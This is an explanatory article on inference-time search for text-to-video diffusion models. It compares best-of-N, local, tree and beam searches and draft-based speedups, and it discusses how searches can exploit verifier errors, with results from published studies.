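# Inference-time search and verifier hacking in video diffusion generation

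## How video diffusion models generate a clip and where search comes in

A text-to-video diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into a short clip matching a written prompt. Each run starts from different noise and produces a different clip, so one run may give a sharp, believable scene and another a dog with five legs. Inference-time search uses this variation by generating several clips for the same prompt, rating them with a verifier, and giving the user the one with the highest rating. The search doesn't change the trained model, and all the extra computation happens when the clips are generated and rated.

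A verifier is any automatic scorer used to rank videos during search. It can be a formula, a trained judge, or a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images or video as input). The videos it ranks, called candidates, can be complete or partly generated clips. The search has no other measure of quality, so errors in the verifier's scores can lead it to choose worse videos.

### From noise to pixels

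Much of the research on video search uses Wan, an open family of models from Alibaba, so its numbers make a good example. Raw video is too large to denoise directly. The models' technical report, *Wan* (2025), describes an autoencoder that shrinks a clip by a factor of four in time and eight in both height and width, storing 16 numbers at each remaining position. The first frame gets its own time slot, and each later group of four frames shares one. An 81-frame clip at 480 by 832 pixels becomes a block of 21 × 60 × 104 positions, with about 2.1 million numbers instead of 97 million. The diffusion model works entirely within this block, called the latent.

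To train the model, engineers take the latent x₀ of a real video, draw a block x₁ of pure Gaussian noise of the same size, and mix the two:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t between 0 and 1.

The network receives the mixture, the value of t and an encoding of the caption. It learns to predict the velocity v = x₁ − x₀, which points from the clean video to the noise, and training penalizes the squared error. Researchers call this flow matching. *Wan* runs t in the opposite direction, but the method is equivalent. Older diffusion models predict the noise instead of the velocity, but the difference matters little here.

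Generation runs the path backwards. Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *CachedSearch*, set out the procedure for the small 1.3-billion-parameter Wan model:

1. A seed, which is just a number, fixes one draw of noise x₁ for the whole clip.
2. The network computes the velocity at the current t, and the sampler moves the latent a short way towards the clean end: new latent = old latent + (new t − old t)·v.
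3. The sampler repeats this 50 times, until t reaches 0. The sequence of latents along the way is the denoising trajectory.
4. The decoding half of the autoencoder turns the last latent into pixels.

Researchers measure compute by the number of function evaluations (NFE), which counts calls to the generating network. In the setup of Saini and colleagues, each step calls the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs so that the clip follows the prompt more closely. Fifty steps therefore take 100 calls. Other groups use the same method but count one evaluation per step, so NFE totals are safer to compare within a paper than between papers.

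All the frames take shape together. In models of this type, every position in the latent exchanges information with every other, across space and time. *VIGOR* (2026) notes that the computation this requires grows with the square of the number of positions. The exchange makes the clip coherent, since the dog's place in the last frame settles alongside its place in the first. The drawback for search is that ten steps in, there is only a noisy version of the entire clip and no finished opening frame to inspect.

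A verifier built for clean video works poorly on such a noisy latent, so a search usually scores the clean-video estimate, which is the model's guess at the finished video. The estimate follows from the mixing formula in one line of algebra: estimate = xₜ − t·v. Early in the trajectory, it is blurred because it amounts to an average over the many clean videos compatible with the noisy latent. *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a main source of error when a search scores candidates partway through the trajectory.

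With a deterministic sampler, steps 2 to 4 involve no randomness, so the seed fixes the whole video and anyone who has it can regenerate the clip exactly. Choosing among videos therefore means choosing among starting noises. Two copies of a half-finished latent will also always end as the same clip, so a search can't branch from that point. To make branching possible, He, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, replace the deterministic sampler with an equivalent random one. It adds a little fresh noise at each step and corrects the velocity to compensate, so one half-finished latent can lead to several different videos.

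### Models that generate in order

Autoregressive video models, also called causal models, produce a clip frame by frame or chunk by chunk, with each one depending on those before it. Many still use diffusion within each chunk. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that denoise the whole clip jointly dominate the field, and that causal models trained in the standard way tend to produce worse-looking video than joint models of the same size.

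They trained a causal model on real video, in which the preceding frames are always correct, and then scored the picture quality of each chunk it generated. When the model continued real footage, quality held steady from the first chunk (0.824) to the twentieth (0.822). When it continued its own output, quality fell to 0.592, because early mistakes carried forward and left the model working from frames unlike those in its training data.

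Generating frames in order has an advantage for search because some frames are finished early, so a program can score them and drop a bad branch before generating the rest. In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) make this case for still images, where branches can also share the computation for the parts they have in common.

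### Why more denoising steps stop helping

The obvious way to use more compute in a diffusion model is to take more, smaller denoising steps. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that the gains typically flatten after a few dozen steps. The sampler approximates a curved path with straight segments. Shorter segments follow the curve more closely, but once they are short enough, the remaining error comes from the directions the network predicts, and extra steps cannot correct it. The result also depends on the starting noise, which can lead to a poor video even if the sampler follows the path exactly.

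Oshima and colleagues found the same for video. Going from 50 steps to 100 or 200 brought only marginal gains, while using comparable computing on more candidates brought larger ones. But they measured the gains in this comparison with the same score that their search was optimizing. The result shows that search raises the score more efficiently than extra steps do, but separate evidence is needed to tell whether the videos improved as much.

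### The verifier and the search algorithm

Ma and colleagues divide search into two parts that researchers can choose independently, a verifier and a search algorithm. The verifier takes a finished sample, plus the prompt if there is one, and returns a single number. The search algorithm takes the verifier, the model and a set of starting noises, and returns the noise whose sample scores best. Their experiments were on images. *Video-T1* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to video with a verifier that receives all the frames.

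The success of a search depends heavily on what information the verifier has. Ma and colleagues began with an "oracle", the final evaluation metric itself. Searching with it worked very well, but this proved only that better samples could be found, since a real user has no such metric. More realistic verifiers take the prompt as input and use a pre-trained model to judge the result. Ma and colleagues also tried verifiers that didn't use the prompt and instead checked how closely the model's guess late in generation resembled the finished picture. These did well on a simple image benchmark but had little effect with detailed prompts.

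On the algorithm side they compared three methods:

- *Random search* draws N independent noises, completes all N samples and keeps the best, a procedure better known as best-of-N. It costs N times the number of steps.
- *Zero-order search* starts from one noise, tries a few close neighbours, moves to whichever scores best and repeats.
- *Search over paths* denoises several samples partway, adds fresh noise to split each into branches, scores the clean estimates, and continues from the strongest.

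Random search, the simplest method, tended to reach the highest verifier score. With 2,880 NFE per prompt and ImageReward (a model trained on human preferences) as the verifier, it scored 1.58, compared with 1.50 for zero-order search, 1.49 for search over paths and 0.97 without search. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the other two methods staying close to where they start. They also regard that as a safeguard, because a narrower search has fewer chances to find samples that the verifier wrongly scores highly.

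The safeguard can reduce quality when the budget is small. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025) gave random and zero-order search 336 NFE each. They compared the results using FID, a distance between a collection of generated images and a collection of real ones, where lower is better. Random search lowered FID from 74.58 to 66.74, while zero-order search lowered it only to 69.15. FID was a held-out measure, meaning a score or human judgement that the search did not optimize.

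### Verifier hacking

Held-out measures are necessary because adding candidates to a pool can never lower the best score in it. A curve of verifier score against search budget will therefore rise for any verifier, including one that returns random numbers. Riise and colleagues found that the expected best score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples for all three image verifiers they tried. Part of that rise comes from better quality and part from verifier error, since the top-scoring candidate is often one that the verifier has overrated.

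In verifier hacking, search raises the verifier's score by exploiting its mistakes, while the quality that score is meant to measure stays flat or falls. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026), an audit of search in video models, describes the danger of a misaligned verifier turning a wider search into reward hacking, the older reinforcement learning term for the same problem.

The term "verifier hacking" comes from Ma and colleagues, who searched for ImageNet pictures using an image classifier as the verifier. One standard metric, the Inception Score, kept improving, but another, FID, started getting worse as the selected pictures became too similar. With a text-to-image model, searching for aesthetic appeal raised the aesthetic rating from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, from 0.71 to 0.69. Searching for a higher CLIPScore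 lowered the aesthetic rating.

Ma and colleagues also used a second held-out measure, having Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash grade the pictures out of 100, and the average rose from 84.29 to about 86 under both of these lopsided searches. How much harm the searches did therefore depends on which held-out measure is used, and a language model acting as grader makes errors of its own. Riise and colleagues saw a steeper trade-off with an autoregressive image model. Picking the picture with the highest aesthetic rating out of 390 raised that rating from 6.06 to 7.19 but lowered CLIPScore from 0.71 to 0.67 and ImageReward from 0.94 to 0.87. The problem therefore comes from selecting hard on a narrow score and is not specific to diffusion models.

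### What video adds

The quality of a video depends on how its frames fit together as well as on each frame. Liu and colleagues stress that the subject must stay consistent from frame to frame and that transitions must be smooth. A verifier therefore has more to assess in a video, and more ways to be wrong.

Candidates also take a long time to generate. Saini and colleagues measured 68.3 seconds on a data-centre GPU for the smallest Wan model to generate one 81-frame clip, about five seconds of footage. At that rate, eight candidates take around nine minutes, and the 256 that Ma and colleagues tried for images would take nearly five hours. Video searches therefore try few candidates, and researchers are under pressure to keep scoring fast too. Saini and colleagues scored each clip with ImageReward, an image model, and averaged its scores over eight of the 81 frames. They acknowledge that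 search can game frame-level verifiers, and they repeated the test with a verifier made for video.

The third difference is that videos, unlike still images, have motion, which a search can sacrifice for other qualities. Suppose the prompt is "a dog runs across a beach" and there are two candidates. In one, the dog gallops from left to right, but its legs blur, its ears change shape as it turns, and two paws merge for a few frames. In the other, the dog holds an attractive running pose and its fur stirs slightly, but it stays in place.

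Most simple scores will favour the second clip. A score for how consistent the dog looks between frames rises when the dog barely changes, and Huang, He and colleagues (2023) warned in *VBench*, a widely used benchmark, that even a frozen clip can score well on such measures. A sharpness score penalizes the blurred legs. An image model that checks frames against the prompt finds a dog, a beach and a running pose in each one. If its score is an average over frames, shuffling them would not change the result, so the score can't show whether the dog ever crossed the beach. Anyone watching would pick the first clip despite the merged paws, because it shows a dog running.

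Search can select a motionless dog only if the model sometimes generates one, and Oshima and colleagues list motionless scenes among the common faults of generated video. Suppose one seed in ten gives a nearly still dog and the verifier always ranks such a clip first. A user who generates a single video gets a still dog 10% of the time. With best-of-8 this rises to 57%, and with best-of-32 to 97%, while the average verifier score also rises.

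Real verifiers show the same tendency, though less consistently. When Oshima and colleagues picked the best of 64 clips by subject consistency, smoothness or frame quality alone, the chosen clips tended to lack movement. When they picked by amount of motion alone, the clips moved a lot but were often incoherent.

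## Generating several complete videos and keeping the best

Best-of-N is the simplest search method, and researchers usually measure the others against it. For a prompt c and N seeds, let G(c, s) be the video that the model makes from seed s, and let V be the verifier. The program picks

i* = the i from 1 to N with the highest V(G(c, sᵢ), c)

and the user receives G(c, sᵢ*). The N runs don't depend on one another, so they can go in any order or on separate machines. The verifier also scores only clean, finished video, which spares it the blurred estimates that trouble a search partway through denoising. For images, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) cites evidence that plain best-of-N matches several more elaborate searches given equal running time, though it can also overfit to its verifier.

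Saini and colleagues give a formula for how fast the best score should rise with the number of candidates, N. If the scores for one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is μ + σ·e(N), where e(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The value of e(N) is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. Each doubling requires twice as many new videos as the one before and adds slightly less to the expected score. For 30 candidates e(N) is about 2.04, so the first four provide about half of the expected gain from generating 30.

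The same algebra applies to a verifier whose scores have a correlation of r with real quality among clips for one prompt. In the normal model, selecting with it raises real quality by only r times the gain from a perfect verifier. At r = 0.3, the search keeps 30% of the available improvement at every N, even though the verifier's scores rise just as they would with a perfect verifier. Real verifiers can do worse because they may badly overrate a rare kind of clip. The normal model leaves out such clips, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one.

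### Searching near one noise

Ma and colleagues proposed zero-order search as a way to reduce that danger. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random noise, called the pivot.
2. Draw N new noises, all at a fixed distance λ from the pivot.
3. Denoise each one completely and score the results.
4. Make the best of them the new pivot, and repeat.

"Zero-order" means that the program uses only the scores and never computes a gradient, the direction in which the score would rise fastest. Computing one would require working backwards through the whole denoising process. Ma and colleagues tried this on ImageNet and found no significant advantage, despite the extra computation. Using more than about four neighbours per round also helped little. A larger λ makes the search move faster through the space of noises.

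Ma and colleagues expected local (zero-order) search to cause less verifier hacking because small steps from a random start reach only part of the noise space. The evidence comes from images and is mixed. On ImageNet, they found that local search preserved more variety among the selected pictures, which limited the damage to FID, while the Inception Score still rose. The benefit is hard to find with text prompts. Searching for aesthetic appeal lowered CLIPScore by the same amount under local search and best-of-N. Grades from Gemini, their held-out judge, were lower under local search than under best-of-N for all four verifiers. With text prompts, local search seems to have produced smaller gains that were no more genuine. The FID result may differ because FID registers a loss of variety, which a score for one picture cannot.

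The infrared experiment by Horstmann and colleagues allows a rough check because they reported both the verifier's score and FID. With a budget of 12 images per prompt, zero-order search achieved 63% of random search's gain in verifier score and 69% of its improvement in FID. Zero-order search therefore improved FID slightly more per unit of verifier gain, but this is a single comparison.

The search has two further drawbacks for video. Its rounds must run one after another, so extra machines help less than they do with best-of-N. And if the pivot produces a dog standing still on the beach, its close neighbours may well do the same, and the search would then use its budget refining a clip that doesn't match the prompt.

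### Video-T1

*Video-T1* was the first broad test of best-of-N on video. Liu and colleagues, who call the method "random linear search", tested it on six open generators with 0.6 to 5 billion parameters, varying N from 1 to 30. OpenSora-v1.2, CogVideoX-2B and CogVideoX-5B denoise the whole clip jointly, while NOVA and two versions of Pyramid-Flow generate it sequentially.

The verifiers were three models and a mixture of them. VisionReward scores a clip using 29 weighted questions, VideoScore was trained on human ratings of several aspects of generated video, and VideoLLaMA3 is a general model for understanding images and video. Liu and colleagues measured the chosen clips with the VBench total, which combines a quality score for how the video looks and moves with a semantic score for how well it matches the prompt.

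| Generator | Total | Quality | Semantic | Multiple objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid-Flow (FLUX) | 81.61 → 86.51 | 84.11 → 87.50 | 71.61 → 82.56 | 61.08 → 88.93 |
| Pyramid-Flow (SD3) | 81.72 → 85.31 | 84.74 → 86.84 | 69.62 → 79.21 | 50.71 → 78.00 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 80.91 → 83.89 | 82.18 → 85.27 | 75.83 → 78.39 | 62.63 → 63.79 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.61 → 84.42 | 82.75 → 84.32 | 77.04 → 84.83 | 62.11 → 84.47 |
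| OpenSora-v1.2 | 79.76 → 81.65 | 81.35 → 81.90 | 73.39 → 80.63 | 63.34 → 66.99 |
| NOVA | 78.56 → 79.80 | 83.79 → 84.99 | 57.63 → 59.03 | 67.87 → 69.89 |

Every generator improved, by 1.2 to 4.9 points. For the three models that generate in order, the figure after the arrow is the better of the results from best-of-N and Tree-of-Frames, a search that branches between frames. Picking the better result by its VBench score gives those rows an extra advantage, but it is probably small because Liu and colleagues report that the two searches converge to similar scores.

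The total score doesn't show where the gains came from. The rows fit a formula that weights the quality score four times as heavily as the semantic score, which measures how well a video matches its prompt. By that formula, the semantic score supplied more than half of CogVideoX-5B's improvement, despite having only a fifth of the weight. For CogVideoX-2B, the quality score supplied more than four fifths of the improvement.

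The largest gains were on "multiple objects", which tests prompts such as "a suitcase and a vase". This task is nearly ideal for best-of-N because one seed may produce both objects and the next only one, and a verifier can detect the difference from a single frame. Even so, three generators barely improved on it.

Motion smoothness and temporal flickering (unwanted changes in brightness or texture between frames) improved much less than most other dimensions. Liu and colleagues suggest that current generators can't control motion precisely enough for smoothness to improve. For flickering, the conference version of their paper points to verifiers built on vision-language models, which have trouble assessing it. Both scores may also have little room to rise. The Wan clips that Saini and colleagues selected with ImageReward averaged 0.991 out of 1 for smoothness and 0.987 for flickering.

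Liu and colleagues also conclude that larger models benefit more from search because they offer a wider range of videos to choose from, but the results only partly support this. NOVA, at the small end of the range, gained least. However, CogVideoX-2B gained slightly more than CogVideoX-5B, and both gained much less than Pyramid-Flow, which has about 2 billion parameters. Because the six generators also differ in design, comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

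As N increased, all the curves rose and then levelled off. The formula for e(N) predicts a slowdown even with a perfect verifier. The generator is another limit, because a search can only select from the clips it produces. For the prompt "A person is clapping", Pyramid-Flow failed to produce believable hand movements however many clips it made.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues let VBench itself choose the clips, which is oracle selection, and plotted the result as a "ground-truth" upper bound for the three verifiers. The bound is circular as a measure of quality because the same score picks and grades the clips, so any clip that VBench overrates counts as a success. The curve shows the highest VBench total those candidates allow, but not how good the best of them would look to a viewer. The three verifiers' curves aren't circular in this way because VBench played no part in choosing their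 clips.

### Smaller gains with other judges

In *FIRM-Video*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a separate best-of-8 test with four judges and three generators, using a randomly chosen clip as the baseline. They trained one of the judges, FIRM-Video-8B, themselves. The others were VideoScore2 and two general vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B. The figures are VBench totals.

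| Clip chosen by | LaVie | CogVideoX-2B | Wan2.1-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | 79.42 | 78.57 | 80.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.03 | 78.49 | 81.43 |
| InternVL3-8B | 80.45 | 78.35 | 81.70 |
| VideoScore2 | 79.95 | 78.67 | 81.64 |
| FIRM-Video-8B | 80.72 | 79.68 | 82.36 |

The best judge added between 1.1 and 2.0 points. On CogVideoX-2B, the one generator in both studies, it added 1.1, compared with 3.0 in *Video-T1*. The smaller pool explains only part of that difference, since by the normal formula eight candidates should bring about 70% of the gain from 30, or roughly 2.1 points. The two groups also started from different scores for the same model (78.57 and 80.91), so their setups differed. The gain was smaller even though Zhang and colleagues favored search by ranking the clips for each VBench dimension by whichever of their judge's scores was most relevant.

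The other three judges did no better than a random pick on CogVideoX-2B, and two scored slightly, but not meaningfully, below it. In a later test on LaVie with 16 candidates, the FIRM-Video judge scored 80.97, 1.03 above a random pick. The random pick therefore scored 79.94, half a point higher than in the table, so chance alone can move these totals by more than the gaps between the three judges and the random pick on CogVideoX-2B.

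On CogVideoX-2B, all three of those judges raised the semantic part of the total score, by 1.4 to 2.9 points, and lowered the quality part, by 0.6 to 0.7. They picked clips that matched the prompt better but looked or moved slightly worse. *Video-T1*'s flat result for this model on multiple objects need not come from a lack of good candidates, since Zhang and colleagues raised the score on the same dimension from 49.16 to 62.88 with only eight clips and their own judge.

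Results improved slowly as the pool of candidates grew. On LaVie, going from two candidates to sixteen raised the FIRM-Video judge's result from 80.36 to 80.97, a gain of about 0.6 points for eight times the computing.

### What the candidates cost

The small Wan model takes 68.3 seconds per clip on one GPU, so best-of-8 takes about 9 minutes. Generating 30 candidates, the largest pool in *Video-T1*, would take about 34 minutes. The 14-billion-parameter Wan model takes 341 seconds per clip, so eight candidates take about 45 minutes.

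Saini and colleagues found that generating several clips at once on the same GPU saves no time, because one clip already keeps the processor fully busy. Throughput fell from 0.92 to 0.90 clips per minute when they ran two at once, and eight at once didn't fit in memory. More GPUs would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

Most of this computation goes into clips that are discarded. In *Test-Time Scaling for Video Diffusion Models via Diagnosis-Guided Candidate Recycling*, He, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue that a rejected clip often fails in only one respect and may still have good motion or a good layout, so they repair such clips and return them to the pool.

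Intervening only when a clip is going wrong can also take less time. *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) compares this approach with best-of-3 on CogVideoX-5B, using the same text-matching score for both. Best-of-3 took 200% more time than generating a single clip and scored 0.787 on VBench, while early intervention took 16.55% more time and scored 0.800. On the small Wan model, best-of-3 was competitive in quality but still took far more time.

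### CachedSearch

Saini and colleagues keep best-of-N as it is but reduce the compute needed for each candidate. Because the search needs candidates only for ranking, their method, CachedSearch, generates a rough draft from every seed, scores the drafts, and then reruns the winning seed at full quality. The sampler is deterministic, so this last run produces exactly the clip that ordinary best-of-N would have produced from the same seed.

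The drafts save time by skipping calls to the network. Whenever the program runs the network, it stores the output minus the input latent. At a skipped call, it adds this stored difference to the current latent and uses the sum as the output. This works because the difference changes slowly from one step to the next. To decide when to skip, the program keeps a running total of how far the latent has drifted since the last real call, as a fraction of the latent's size. Once the total passes 0.10, it runs the network again and resets the total. It never skips during the first five or last five steps.

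With this rule, the small Wan model skips about half of its 50 steps, and a draft takes 34.7 seconds. The cost of a search with eight candidates is then

8 × 34.7 + 68.3 ≈ 346 seconds,

or 63% of the 546 seconds for ordinary best-of-8. With two candidates there is no saving, because the final full run uses up what the drafts saved. With 16 the cost falls to 57%, and with 32 to 54%.

Over 50 prompts, ordinary best-of-8 raised the average ImageReward score by 0.752 compared with a single clip, and CachedSearch raised it by 0.712, or 94.7% as much. The highest-scoring draft matched the highest-scoring full clip for only 64% of the prompts, but the loss in score was still small because most of the mistakes were between clips with nearly equal scores.

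Saini and colleagues also state that, for the same budget, CachedSearch can try eight candidates instead of four and gain 38% more. But by their timings, the eight take 346 seconds and the four take 273. A budget of 273 seconds allows about six drafts and a final run. Under their statistical model of ranking errors, six drafts would gain about 12% more than four full clips.

There are simpler ways to make a draft, such as using fewer denoising steps or a lower resolution. Saini and colleagues tested both with the same prompts and seeds:

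| Type of draft | Speed-up per draft | Rank correlation with full clips | Same winner | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped network calls | 1.97× | 0.905 | 64% | 90.1% |
| Half-length: 25 steps instead of 50 | 1.98× | 0.512 | 44% | 72.6% |
| Half-resolution: 352 × 608 pixels instead of 480 × 832 | 2.33× | 0.060 | 18% | −0.8% |

The first row shows 90.1%, not the earlier 94.7%, because the table calculates the percentage kept for each prompt and then averages those percentages, while the earlier figure divides one average gain by the other. 90.1% is the fair figure to compare with the other two rows.

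A draft made with half the sampling steps still has the full number of frames, but the sampler takes larger steps and so follows a somewhat different path from the same noise. The draft may be a good video, but its score only loosely predicts the quality of the 50-step version. Skipping model calls changes the original path much less.

Half-resolution drafts can't predict which full-size clip will be best. Their latents have a different shape, so the same seed produces different starting noise and therefore a different video. Choosing by these drafts worked no better than choosing at random. Lower resolution would do no harm if the final clip were generated at that resolution too.

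The savings depend on the generator. At the same threshold, CogVideoX-5B kept 75.2% of the gain. Saini and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.05 to reach 85.9%. LTX-Video, a 2-billion-parameter model, stayed below 85% at every setting they tried.

These percentages are based on scores from ImageReward, the verifier used in the search, so they show how much of the verifier's gain remains when clips are chosen from drafts. Saini and colleagues also rescored clips for 467 prompts with another scoring model, VideoScore. By its scores, the clips ImageReward picked from full-quality candidates achieved only 21.2% of the possible improvement, and those it picked from drafts achieved 18.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. It is unclear whether the low figures reflect ImageReward's errors or VideoScore's, but the choice of verifier clearly mattered far more than the use of drafts.

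A user could save another minute by accepting the winning draft and skipping the final run. Saini and colleagues advise against this because the drafts show slightly less motion than the full clips, and the learned judges' scores don't reflect that loss. They found it safer to save time by stopping weak candidates early. In one test, they ran all eight drafts to step 20, scored a rough preview of each, and finished only the best four. This cut the whole search, including the final full-quality run, from 346 seconds to 256, while the share of the gain it kept fell only from 90.1% to 88.6%.

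## Tree and beam search during generation

Best-of-N generates every clip in full, including the ones it rejects. Tree and beam searches run several partial videos side by side, score them, drop the low scorers and split the survivors into new branches. If weak clips can be recognised partway through, the computation saved by stopping them can go to stronger ones.

The search can score finished opening frames if the generator is autoregressive, but it has to use the clean-video estimate or the latent itself if the model denoises all frames jointly.

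### Tree-of-Frames

Liu and colleagues designed Tree-of-Frames for autoregressive generators, alongside their tests of best-of-N. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the user's prompt into three: the opening scene, the action and the expected ending.
2. The generator makes N different first frames, the roots of N trees. The verifier compares each one with the scene description, checking objects, counts, colours and positions.
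3. The generator extends the surviving branches. The verifier now uses the action description and looks for steady motion and a consistent subject.
4. After each round the program adds the new scores to each branch's running total and drops the branches that fall below average.
5. At the end the verifier compares the clip with the description of the ending, and the program returns the branch with the highest total.

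For the prompt "a dog runs across a beach", the verifier would first check only for a dog on a beach, then check whether the dog is running once there are frames that could show it. While each frame is still denoising, the program also makes two yes-or-no checks: whether the picture is clear enough to judge and, if so, whether it is likely to turn out well. A "no" on the second check ends that branch.

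Tree search reduces compute by narrowing the tree quickly. Suppose the program starts with eight first frames, drops half the branches at each step and adds no new ones. Over a 20-step clip, it carries 8, 4 and 2 branches in the first three steps and a single branch for the remaining 17, so it generates 31 steps in total. Eight complete clips would take 160. If every branch split in two at every step, the splitting would cancel the pruning and the search would use as much compute as best-of-N. Liu and colleagues therefore add branches only when the search moves from one stage to the next.

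The measured savings are smaller than in this idealised case but still large. The table gives each method's computation in GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations).

| Generator | Best-of-N | Tree-of-Frames | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid-Flow (FLUX) | 5.22 × 10⁷ | 1.62 × 10⁷ | 69% |
| Pyramid-Flow (SD3) | 3.66 × 10⁷ | 1.13 × 10⁷ | 69% |
| NOVA | 4.02 × 10⁶ | 1.41 × 10⁶ | 65% |

Liu and colleagues report comparable VBench totals for Tree-of-Frames and best-of-N with these amounts of compute. The evidence that both methods level off at the same score is weaker, because the researchers ran Tree-of-Frames with at most seven first frames, compared with up to 30 candidates for best-of-N, and extrapolated the upper end of the Tree-of-Frames curve from a fitted formula.

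### Diffusion latent beam search

Oshima and colleagues search along the denoising trajectory, so their method suits models that generate all frames together. The program keeps B noisy latents, called beams. At every denoising step, it makes K slightly different continuations of each beam, scores all K × B of them, and keeps the best B.

The score comes from the clean-video estimate. In the notation of models that predict noise, the estimate is

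ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − αₜ)·ε) / √αₜ

where zₜ is the current latent, ε is the noise that the network predicts in it, and αₜ runs from nearly 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean latent. The formula removes the predicted noise and rescales what is left, which is the same job that xₜ − t·v does for a flow-matching model. The next latent is then

zₜ₋₁ = √αₜ₋₁·ẑ₀ + √(1 − αₜ₋₁ − σₜ²)·ε + σₜ·(fresh noise)

All K continuations of a beam share the first two terms and differ only in the fresh noise, whose strength is σₜ. The program computes a new clean-video estimate for each continuation, decodes it to pixels and passes it to the verifier.

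Here is a small run with B = 2 and K = 3, using invented scores:

| Step | Continuations of beam 1 | Continuations of beam 2 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.52, 0.47, 0.61 | 0.58, 0.44, 0.50 | 0.61 and 0.58 |
| Second | 0.66, 0.63, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.62, 0.60 | 0.66 and 0.63 |

After the first step, each starting noise still has one descendant, and these two become the new beams 1 and 2. After the second step, both remaining beams descend from the first starting noise, because the program ranks all six continuations together and doesn't reserve a place for descendants of the second. At the last step, it returns the better of the two finished videos.

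Best-of-N and greedy search are special cases of this procedure. K = 1 gives best-of-N, because there is nothing to prune until the end. B = 1 gives greedy search, which follows a single latent and takes the highest-scoring continuation at each step. Greedy search would have kept only the 0.61 branch after the first step, leaving no alternative if that score was wrong. In experiments with 16 or 32 continuations per step, the best results came from using several beams and a K of 4 to 16.

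Oshima and colleagues added a lookahead estimator to give a clearer picture early in generation than the one-step estimate does. From each continuation, the program runs a few large deterministic steps, usually six, to reach a clean latent. It scores that latent, discards it, and resumes the search from the original noisy one. Even two or three lookahead steps clearly beat the one-step estimate, though the benefit flattened as the number grew. The lookahead is still a guess, since the real trajectory will receive fresh noise at every later step and may produce a different result.

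Oshima and colleagues compared the methods on Latte, an older open video model, using a verifier that combines several quality scores with weights fitted to a vision-language model's ratings. Beam search reached the highest verifier scores as the budget grew to 32 continuations per step, while gains from best-of-N and greedy search slowed or stopped on some prompt sets. Eight continuations with lookahead did at least as well as 32 without it. The comparison slightly favours beam search, because they tried several splits between B and K at each budget and reported only the best.

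They also tested CogVideoX-5B and the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1 model on about 20 prompts from each of two sets, and the verifier's score rose substantially for both. The held-out evidence is more informative than this rise. VideoScore, which was not used in the search or to fit the verifier's weights, also rated the beam-search videos higher. Three human raters compared beam search with lookahead, at 2,500 NFE, against best-of-64, at 3,200 NFE, and generally preferred the beam-search videos for every model and prompt set.

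The number of function evaluations (NFE) excludes the compute used to decode and score candidates, which is where the two methods differ most. Best-of-64 decodes and scores 64 finished videos, while beam search with eight continuations does the same for eight previews at nearly every one of 50 steps, or almost 400 previews. Oshima and colleagues also compared the methods by running time on Latte, and beam search still performed better.

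The balance between denoising and decoding time may differ on other models. In *LatSearch*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed the small Wan model on a data-centre GPU at 1.35 seconds per denoising step and 1.85 seconds to decode a 33-frame clip. At that speed, decoding 400 previews would take about 12 minutes, while generating one clip takes 77 seconds. Six lookahead steps on this model would take over four times as long as decoding the result, whereas Oshima and colleagues describe lookahead as nearly free because decoding and scoring account for most of their computation.

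### Scoring without a full decode

In LatSearch, Zhao and colleagues avoid decoding the noisy latent by training a vision-language model to score it directly. The model takes the latent, the step number and the prompt, and returns scores for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt.

Training such a judge requires labels for half-finished latents, which nobody can rate by eye. Zhao and colleagues generated 5,000 videos from 1,000 prompts, saved latents during generation, and scored each finished video. To label a saved latent, they multiplied the finished video's scores by the latent's similarity to the final one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This raised the benchmark result by 1.94 points, compared with 0.41 when every step received the full score.

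The search itself has four steps:

1. Make six candidates by adding small random changes to one starting noise, and denoise them separately.
2. At steps 10, 15 and 20 of 50, score the surviving candidates and turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Draw at random with those probabilities, as many times as there are candidates, and keep every candidate that comes up at least once.
4. After step 20, keep only the candidate with the highest total probability across the rounds, and finish that one.

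A candidate with probability p of being picked on each draw survives a round of N draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If six candidates look equally good, each has a 67% chance of surviving six draws, so the first round removes about two of them. A candidate with only a 5% chance per draw still survives 26% of the time, so a good clip that the judge underrates can still survive. Zhao and colleagues found that this random draw beat always keeping the top scorers by 0.42 points.

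They tested the method on the small Wan model with VBench-2.0, a newer benchmark covering creativity, common sense, controllability, human figures and physics. In the best-of-4 row, a judge scores finished videos.

| Method | Sampler | VBench-2.0 average | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single clip | Standard | 51.90 | 77 s |
| Best-of-4 | Standard | 52.80 | 284 s |
| LatSearch | Standard | 53.84 | 182 s |
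| LatSearch | DPM-Solver++ | 55.25 | 164 s |

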